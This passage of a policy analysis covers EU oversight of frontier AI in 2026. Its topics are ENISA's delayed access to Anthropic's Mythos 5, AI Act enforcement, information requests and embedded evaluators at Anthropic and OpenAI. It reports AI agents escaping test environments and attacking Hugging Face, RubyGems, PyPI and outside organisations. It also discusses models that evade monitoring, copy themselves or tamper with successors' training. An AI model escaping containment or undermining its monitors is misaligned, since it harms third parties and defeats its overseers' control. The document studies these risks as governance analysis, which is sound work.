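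The known terms of ENISA's access suggest something narrower than a safety evaluation. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defence. For example, it can have the model search a hospital's software for flaws and count them. A safety evaluator would also test the model as an attacker would, for example by trying to persuade it to write ransomware, which a defence-only condition may well forbid.

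Anthropic launched the newest version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, but only for verified organisations. ENISA did not get this version either, and Techzine's source says the UK AI Security Institute did not receive it. The British institute cannot fine anyone, so fear of regulators is probably not the whole explanation.

OpenAI looks much quicker than Anthropic. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is somewhat favourable to OpenAI, because ENISA had already arranged access to one of OpenAI's models and because Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. In both cases, ENISA began testing after other people were already using the model.

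### Why did it take so long?

Anthropic has explained why it restricted Mythos, but it declined to comment on ENISA's access in September. The fullest explanation comes from the European side. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source close to the talks who said in June that the priority was to agree on terms and a framework for secure access. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch news agency report carried by Nieuws.nl, adds that the two sides negotiated over how far ENISA could use the model.

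The security concern was reasonable. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One was Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, but BDM reports only an attempt. An agency that misconfigured a test in a similar way could attack real systems by accident, so ENISA needed an isolated environment before it ran its first test.

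The dates show roughly how much of the delay each obstacle can explain.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April to 29 May | 44 | Anthropic had not offered access. |
| 29 May to 30 June | 32 | The two sides had not agreed terms. The US ban applied for 13 to 26 of these days. |
| 30 June to 2 August | 33 | Talks continued. Mythos 5 initially returned only to approved American organisations. |
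| 2 August to 10 September | 39 | Talks continued, but the Commission could now use its enforcement powers. |

The length of the ban is an estimate. Anthropic released the models in June, the order followed three days later, and CEPS described it on 17 June, so the ban began between 4 and 17 June. It covered at most 26 of the 104 days between the offer and the announcement. Its indirect effect may have been larger, because it is unclear whether Anthropic or Washington decided that only American organisations would get Mythos 5 back at first. Negotiations took up most of the remaining time, and outsiders can't tell which side was slower without seeing the draft terms.

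The Commission bears some responsibility for the last 39 days. Regnier had said in May that it would make sure to get access, "if needed", once its powers began, but it apparently never used them. A formal demand might not have saved much time, however. In the hypothetical case of the hospital tests, the Commission needed four weeks from the scientific panel's alert to the first day of access. On that schedule, a procedure begun on 2 August would have given it access at the end of the month, less than two weeks before the announcement.

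A formal demand could have given deeper access, because it can cover a version of the model without safeguards and the code of the filters. The prospect of such a demand may have made Anthropic more flexible in August, but the Commission has not said so, and the end of the American ban explains the timing about as well.

It is also uncertain how much harm the wait did. CEPS estimates that defenders have about six months before an open model matches a new frontier capability. Counted from April, that period would end in October, so ENISA got its access with about a month left. But Hans de Vries of ENISA told the Parliament in May that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix their own flaws. LaCasse, who reports these remarks in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, writes that de Vries did not expect a "doomsday".

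### Is a release to partners a release?

Throughout the spring it was unclear whether the AI Act applied to Mythos. The broader dispute is about models that only the developer uses. Mythos had users outside Anthropic, but the company had picked each of them.

CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's research exclusion, since the programme probably didn't count as real-world testing, which the exclusion doesn't cover. This is hard to accept because the partners were searching for flaws in software that people rely on every day, which is ordinary security work with a finished tool, even if Anthropic also learned from it. The legal definition of making a model available also doesn't require a minimum number of customers or a price.

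Anthropic has a better argument based on where the model is used. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that its first partners were mainly American. Their use of the model in the United States is not supply in the EU, though use by their European offices probably would be. CMS also raises the case where a provider blocks its model in the EU but someone uses it to hack systems there. The Act applies to AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but it is doubtful whether a break-in counts as using the output.

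Project Glasswing later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and ENISA. NATO has its headquarters in Brussels, but the Act excludes military uses. ENISA, which wanted to test Mythos, is a civilian agency in Greece, so Anthropic may have made the model available in the EU by giving ENISA access. The company could argue that lending a model to a public body for tests is not a commercial activity, and a court might well agree. But a cautious lawyer could advise a developer not to give European testers access to its unreleased models. The Commission could remove this worry by stating in its guidelines that access for official testing does not by itself place a model on the market.

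The dispute mattered much less for Mythos 5 once Europeans could use Fable 5. If both came from the same large training run, the Commission would treat releasing Fable 5 to the public as putting Mythos 5 on the market too, and from 2 August it could have demanded the restricted version. The question remains open for Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart in April and May, and for any later model that a company shows only to partners.

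Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, may have weakened its position at the May hearing. According to LaCasse, she hoped that Anthropic would have taken the precautions in the Code of Practice if and when Mythos reached the general public. If giving partners access already counted as a release, those precautions were due in April. Sioli was answering politicians, not giving a legal opinion, but Anthropic's lawyers could quote her.

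Regulators also have reason to be careful about punishing limited releases. The Code lists staged access as a possible safety measure, and Mondaq's legal commentary *New era of compliance in the EU* treats Project Glasswing as an example. A company with a dangerous model should be free to start with a few vetted users. But it should complete its risk assessment before they get the model, because 200 organisations have many employees, and any one of them could leak a password. Treating a limited release as a release would require the company to finish the assessment first and still allow staged access.

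#### The gap before August

Before 2 August the Commission could ask for meetings, documents and access, but Anthropic could refuse without risking a fine. Sioli told the Parliament that this would change, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model's availability (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* pointed out that the Commission had not used its power to designate models as posing systemic risk. Designation would have settled whether Mythos was in the stricter class, but it would not have given ENISA access because the Commission still couldn't enforce the resulting duties.

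Members of the European Parliament concluded that EU rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos, while CEPS argued that existing law mostly covered them. The Parliament's complaint was fair in May, but only because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August. Limited releases expose the real gap in the rules, which lawmakers or a court would have to close.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

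The Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, COM(2026) 577, on 7 July, a week after the American ban ended. Member states had been pressing for a strategy since April, and the export controls made it more urgent, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

The European Commission's press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that advanced models "must be evaluated" before companies place them on the EU market. This restates the duty that providers already have under the Act, and the plan does not add an official test or approval step. The Commission promises more capacity to carry out evaluations and easier access for European defenders.

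| Measure | Responsible | Deadline | Money for this measure | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Commission, through a call | 2027 | No sum given | Supports evaluations under the Act and the Code |
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 | No sum given | Guidance that complements Article 55(1)(b), without new duties |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | No sum given; participants pay their own costs | Not for checking compliance with the Act |

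#### The evaluation capacity

Only the first of these measures is about testing models before release. The Commission will invite bids to set up a European evaluator that must cover cybersecurity and may cover other fields, such as biology. Providers could use it as their external evaluator under the Code. Its reports would then reach the AI Office with the Model Report, and it would warn officials early if it found a new risk.

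Providers would still choose their evaluators, and they could keep going to METR or the British institute. A European evaluator would need staff at least as good and would have to be available at short notice. Its link to the AI Office could put companies off, since the European Commission expects the evaluator to support the office's regulatory work.

#### The blueprint and the platform

The blueprint responds directly to programmes like Project Glasswing. The Commission accepts that safety can justify restricted access but objects that providers often don't disclose how they choose participants. Its guidance will suggest criteria for different types of applicant, such as public authorities, power companies and researchers, and security requirements for those that get access. It should also encourage providers to tell the EU early about planned programmes.

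The blueprint should also set out in advance what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government cuts Europeans off from a model. The Commission will explore joint purchasing with member states.

The testing platform will let hospitals, banks and other operators try out AI tools on simulated networks without endangering real ones. They must bring their own access keys, so an operator can test Mythos there only if it has obtained access elsewhere. The Commission distinguishes this work from safety evaluation. For example, a trial might help an operator decide whether to buy a model by showing that it finds 80% of the flaws in a simulated power grid, but it wouldn't show whether criminals could talk the model into attacking the grid.

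#### The money

The large sums in the plan are not for testing models before release. About €200 million will go to research on AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI by the end of the current EU budget period. The European Innovation Council's investment fund will put €100 million into strategic defence technology start-ups, including some in cybersecurity and AI. The AI Office's tender for technical help with evaluations is worth €9.08 million, equal to about 4.5% of the research money.

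Europe's own frontier models would cost far more. The Commission puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private.

### Would the plan have shortened the wait for Mythos?

The blueprint would have made little difference during the first 44 days, when Anthropic had made no offer, because it won't oblige a provider to make one. It might have encouraged Anthropic to tell the EU about Project Glasswing before the launch, which would have started the talks sooner.

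The blueprint could have saved the most time in June and July. With security rules and standard terms already in place, ENISA could have replied to the offer within days instead of negotiating a framework from the beginning. The case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that access can be quick once an agency and a company have arranged it before.

No European guidance could have overridden the American ban, but a contingency plan could have directed defenders to other models in the meantime, including open ones, which the Commission recommends anyway. Those models would have been weaker, but still good enough to show a company that it was running software with a five-year-old flaw.

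### Reactions and progress

Bertuzzi describes the plan as mostly recommendations and reports that critics see it as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. Le Monde Informatique's *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité* calls it timid and objects that it cannot bind the models, most of which are American. The plan is not binding, but the Commission has been able to bind the models' providers under the AI Act since August. The criticism applies most strongly to the blueprint, which companies can ignore without breaking any rule.

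In the Parliament's debate, the Finnish member Aura Salla argued that Europe depends on others mainly for infrastructure and has too few companies at the frontier. Her Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned companies to expect hackers who use the latest models. The industry mainly disputed that the Act applies before launch at all. OpenAI had been more open to outside involvement in May. Its executive George Osborne, who was offering the EU a model while Anthropic was still holding one back, said then that AI labs should not be the "sole arbiters of cyber safety".

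Progress since July has been uneven. The AI Office has proposed its criteria for external evaluators, and ENISA has its two models. The blueprint and the platform are due by the end of December, but the European Commission still described both as future work when it last updated its page on the *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 24 November.

Staffing could slow the rest of the plan. In June Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The same people have to supervise providers, work with the new evaluator and help with the access rules.

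On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for international cooperation on testing and evaluating frontier models. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that she also said she would invite the main AI laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", and that she may invite Canada and the United Kingdom too. The Action Plan already provides for joint work on methods through a network of government institutes, which the British institute coordinates.

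Shared tests would address part of the industry's complaint about delay, because a developer could prepare one secure environment instead of three. They could also give European officials pre-launch results, which ENISA's own access has not provided. But a company might show the British institute less if the institute passed its findings to a regulator such as the AI Office. The partners would have to agree in advance which results the Commission may use in a case against a provider, and von der Leyen has not yet proposed such a rule.

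## The first requests for information, August to October 2026

Joint tests with other governments are still only an idea, but the Commission has begun using its own powers, starting with requests for documents. Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office asked providers to explain how they protect, test and monitor their models.

### What changed on 2 August

Providers' duties had already applied for a year by 2 August 2026 and did not change that day, but a provider that refused to cooperate now risked a fine. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had told the Parliament in June that it would become mandatory to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to models. Stan (2026) went further in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writing that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is too strong, because it is disputed whether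 this power applies before a model's first launch.

In the first year, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks about how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. The European Commission says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the office will continue these talks and may intensify them. It reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Mätzler remembers the supervision before August as very cooperative.

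Talks are faster than formal requests, because an engineer can explain in an hour what a lawyer would need a week to write down. But under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for false or incomplete answers only when they respond to a formal request, so a provider risks much less by being vague in talks.

### What the AI Office asked

The requests of 24 August had the title "Simple request for information", though Mätzler warns that they were less simple than that. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described the subjects two days later in an interview, published in French as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*:

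- **Security.** The Commission wants to know how providers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get, and what providers do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how providers keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

Virkkunen said in October that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

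The questions about external evaluation are the most relevant to testing before release. Signatories of the Code already describe their external tests in Model Reports, but companies outside the Code don't have to submit these reports. With answers from both groups, the AI Office can compare a developer that gave evaluators one week with one that gave them six weeks.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. News reports sometimes merge these questions with the ones about safety. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), for example, describes the EU as questioning dozens of companies after a series of incidents. Many of those companies probably had to answer only about copyright and transparency. The number asked about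 safety is not public.

### Who received the requests?

In August Virkkunen said only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. Others had not, she said, because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This second description seemed to fit OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-September, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission still had not said whether either company had received a formal request.

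In October she was more specific. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports an interview in which she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with "some Chinese companies" that she did not identify. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed the Code, so a formal request would be one of the AI Office's few ways to learn how they test their models.

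It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. They may have been among the first recipients in August, or the Commission may have written to them later, once it was no longer satisfied with the talks. A later date fits Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) slightly better. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the two companies had volunteered documents about their incidents, and the AI Office sent requests after judging the documents insufficient.

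Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The deadlines for responding and the responses themselves are not public. The October reports describe requests for information and mention no findings, evaluations, corrective measures or fines.

### The incidents behind the requests

Euronews links the requests to two incidents from the summer. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

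Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such escapes. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out. A Commission official, who spoke anonymously, said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but thought the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face also affected customers in the EU.

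The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison supports having a rule, but it doesn't show that the AI Act contains one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. When a model breaks into a stranger's server, the company isn't supplying it to anyone in the course of business. Scannell's argument about completely new models therefore fits the Act's text better.

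The official's position is also narrower than that of Virkkunen, who says in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of models. Both statements can be true if providers have duties during testing that the Commission chooses not to enforce until something goes wrong, but in that case the Act does little to prevent the first escape.

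The requests would probably be lawful even if Scannell is right. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the AI Office may ask how they secure and test those models. If the escaped model came from the same large training run as a released one, the Commission would treat the two as one model anyway. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself.

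#### An incident that OpenAI did not report

The AI Office can only ask about incidents it has heard of. In May, OpenAI's models also escaped from a test and attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to Cornelißen, outside researchers gave the first public account on 11 September. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act requires.

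The duty to report serious incidents already applied in May, but the Commission's power to fine did not. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish a failure from that period. The Commission could reply that the failure continued for as long as the report was missing. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI still hadn't filed the report in August.

On the day the researchers published their account, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond by saying it has shut down one model and now uses another. He would prefer regulators to specify preventive measures, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

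The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts feared many incidents go unreported. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool could help, since a worried engineer could use it to report an escape that management has not disclosed.

### From documents to a test

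The AI Office can use a request for documents to prepare for an evaluation. Suppose it asks a provider how much access it gave its external evaluators, and the provider answers that the access was "extensive". The office then asks for the contract and the test records, which show that the evaluators had five days of access through an API and could not switch off the filters.

The office now knows that the external test was weak, but not whether the model can break into a hospital's network. If the provider has no better evidence, more documents won't answer that question. The Commission can then use Article 92 to demand access to the model, because the documents were insufficient to judge whether the provider complies. If the model's test results are bad, the Commission can request safeguards or the model's withdrawal under Article 93.

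A provider might also not answer at all. According to Euractiv, the Commission would then send a second request, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too. Similarly, under EU competition law a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered, but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that waits for the second request risks a fine.

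The scientific panel can also start the process. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least one third of the members must authorise a request for information, which means 20 people in a panel of 60. That is less than the simple majority needed for a formal alert, so a minority of worried experts can get questions to a provider before persuading the others.

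#### What the documents can show

Documents are the best evidence of what a company did, but much weaker evidence of what its model can do, partly because the numbers in them depend on the company's choices. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

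Suppose a model gets 100 such tasks. It completes 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. OpenAI's rule gives:

(20 + 30) / 100 = 50%

If refusals count as failures, the same model scores 20%. An official with all three numbers can calculate both scores, and OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one. But only a test on a version that doesn't refuse can show how many of the 30 refused tasks the model would have completed.

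Martino Lena's other example from the same report is harder to deal with. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released it anyway and relied on the model's underlying alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. The report discloses the decision, so the AI Office can ask for the reasons, but it can't tell from those alone whether the safeguard works.

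She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where providers have to make such judgments, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. This would take little effort, make vague answers easier to spot, and help the office choose which models to test. Uuk has called information requests a necessary first step that is not enough on its own, and the 30 refused tasks illustrate why.

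### Open-weight models and the limits of recall

Starting with written requests for information does little harm if the AI Office can still act on the answers months later. It usually can when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can add a filter or switch the model off for everyone. The company can't do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights.

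The invented model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes:

800 × 8 / 1 = 6,400 seconds

That is less than two hours. Even if the Commission ordered a recall on the afternoon of the release, people around the world could already have copies and could pass them on without the developer's help.

A withdrawal would still have some effect. The developer would have to take down its own files, and banks and hospitals would probably stop using the model. But criminals would keep it, and they are the users who matter most for a risk such as cyber offence.

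The EU is already testing Chinese open-weight models to assess their capabilities and limitations, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026). The tests are part of its response to cybersecurity risks from AI. It is unclear which EU body runs the tests, which models it has chosen and what it has found.

Testers of open models can download the weights, so they don't need an invitation like the one ENISA waited for with Mythos 5. This gives them deeper access than most evaluators get to a closed model, but they get it on the same day as everyone else. If they discover after four weeks that the model is good at attacking hospitals, they can warn the hospitals, but it is too late to influence the release.

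Testing open-weight models is most useful before their weights are published, but that is also when the Commission's right to demand access is most doubtful. A developer could reduce this problem by first selling access through an API for a month or two. The model would then be on the market, so the Commission could clearly demand the weights and test them before they became public.

#### Would strict duties burden open developers most?

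Developers of open models can object that strict duties would burden them most. A company with a closed model can launch it behind filters, admit vetted users first and fix problems as they appear. An open developer has to make the weights themselves safe enough before publishing them, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. It also can't answer the AI Office's questions about monitoring well, because it doesn't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

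The objection is also about cost. If outside tests for each of the Code's four main risks cost €500,000, the total is €2 million per model. That is 0.2% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, but 10% for one that gives its model away and earns €20 million from support contracts. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

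The cost argument applies to small developers, whether or not they publish their models' weights. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models and can easily afford the tests, while a small company with a closed model would struggle as much as one with an open model. Public money for evaluators would help both kinds of small company without lowering the standard.

The extra work before publication is harder to avoid, but it reflects a real difference in risk. It makes sense to demand more certainty from open developers because they can't correct a missed danger after release, as closed developers can. The duties should still depend on what the model can do. If its weights add little to what people can already download, a long delay would burden the developer considerably and protect almost nobody.

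A more serious problem is that a developer outside Europe could publish its model's weights under a licence that forbids EU users to download them. Law-abiding European companies would lose access to the model, while criminals would ignore the licence. The Commission would need the developer's own government to require tests before publication, because a request for documents or a fine can't solve this problem. In her October interview, Virkkunen called for international rules on the risks of AI.

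## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

Tests that begin once a model's weights are public come too late to influence the release. Even with a closed model, a company may use it internally for months before an outsider sees it. In September 2026 several AI companies promised to give evaluators earlier access. The European Commission calls this "embedded evaluation", in which qualified, independent outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily started such programmes, which EU law doesn't require.

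### What a test before release can miss

Pre-release tests usually cover one nearly finished model for a few weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model for its own work. For example, a misaligned model might set up an unsupervised copy of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it.

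Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. An evaluator with only API access can't find out whether the company monitors all its internal agents, or what its staff do when an alarm goes off.

Internal records also contain far more behaviour than any test. Suppose a model tries to get round its restrictions once in 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has this chance of seeing it happen at least once:

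1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is less than 10%. If the company's staff have already given the model a million tasks, the records should contain about ten attempts. The evaluator still has to find them, and may miss most of them if the company's monitoring is poor. But an embedded evaluator can also test the monitoring by planting fake attempts and counting how many are flagged.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risks from agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The assessment period was not tied to any model's release, so a company could not avoid the assessment by keeping a model unreleased.

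### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

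On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

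METR published its first results three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A test of a finished model could hardly measure this, because the speedup depends on how staff use the model.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a serious criticism, because such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

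External evaluators can sometimes find mistakes without working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) had far less internal material for its review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, but it noticed that the company had counted one missing response in a small staff survey as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research. By November, it had extensive internal data and no longer had to rely on such indirect evidence.

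### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research and METR had already tested OpenAI's models. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal calculations.

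| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Its own conclusions, with redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI: six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions |
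| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI: two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | Its own findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

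Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The table draws partly on OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI gives each team only what it considers necessary for the task, which can include source code, training data and earlier versions of a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to selected tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to employee-like access.

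Apollo is also dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

Access to staff is another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

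This falls short of Altman's promise, as the critics say, but it can still be a clear improvement on a test before release. METR can sample successive versions of a model from the training run, read the monitoring records and set its own priorities within the run. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to rely on an API and OpenAI's answers about incidents.

Transluce's six weeks are less impressive. They amount to 30 business days, only ten more than the Code of Practice suggests for an ordinary test, and some of those days fall during the holidays because the period starts in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

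#### Payment

Like METR, Transluce isn't accepting payment for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and provides devices and a temporary workspace. But for ordinary outside tests, OpenAI offers to compensate all assessors, though some decline, and never ties payment to the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

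Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. Its findings are meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve the model, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the model safer, but a team that helps fix a model shouldn't be the only one to judge the result.

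### Who decides what the public can read

The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to submit their papers for written approval. The embedded evaluators have more freedom. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication.

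Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

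The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Transluce can study at least one such model, and outsiders otherwise know least about these models. If Transluce found a serious problem, the public would not learn of it from its report, although the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how much a company can remove from an evaluator's report without a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason, especially in a report about the dangers of faster AI research. But METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and readers who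 can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

METR partly addressed this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Marking redactions this way doesn't let readers check the conclusion, but it shows them how much of it they have to take on trust.

Evaluators placed inside AI companies could also help the AI Office. If the Office needs the redacted evidence to judge whether a provider complies with the AI Act, it can send the provider a request for information that asks for the unredacted report. The Act's confidentiality rules would protect the secrets in it. The provider might object that the report concerns a model outside the Act's scope, but it could no longer claim that there was nothing to request.

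### Proposals for stronger terms

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September sets a higher standard than OpenAI's pilots. In addition to its conditions on independence, it calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments. It also calls for them to be allowed to speak one-on-one with relevant staff, report directly to the company's board, and disclose their methods, access and terms of work.

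Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, but it accepted a pilot well below the Forum's standard. This was probably sensible for a first attempt, since Transluce disclosed the limits, but OpenAI now knows that an organisation that helped write the standard will accept less than it requires.

The Forum would allow a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. These grounds are fairly broad, and Anthropic could probably have defended most of its redactions in METR's report as protecting intellectual property. A stricter rule could require the company to give an outside body, such as the AI Office, a reason for each redaction.

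Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on method and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI tests four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear attempt in the logs would refute this claim, but finding none in incomplete logs would not prove it. The method forces developers to commit to testable claims, but they could avoid scrutiny of a risk by making no claim about it. Evaluators therefore also need time to look for problems that nobody has mentioned.

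The Commission cites a white paper by the research organisation GovAI as another example of embedded evaluation. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, also signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity.

### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

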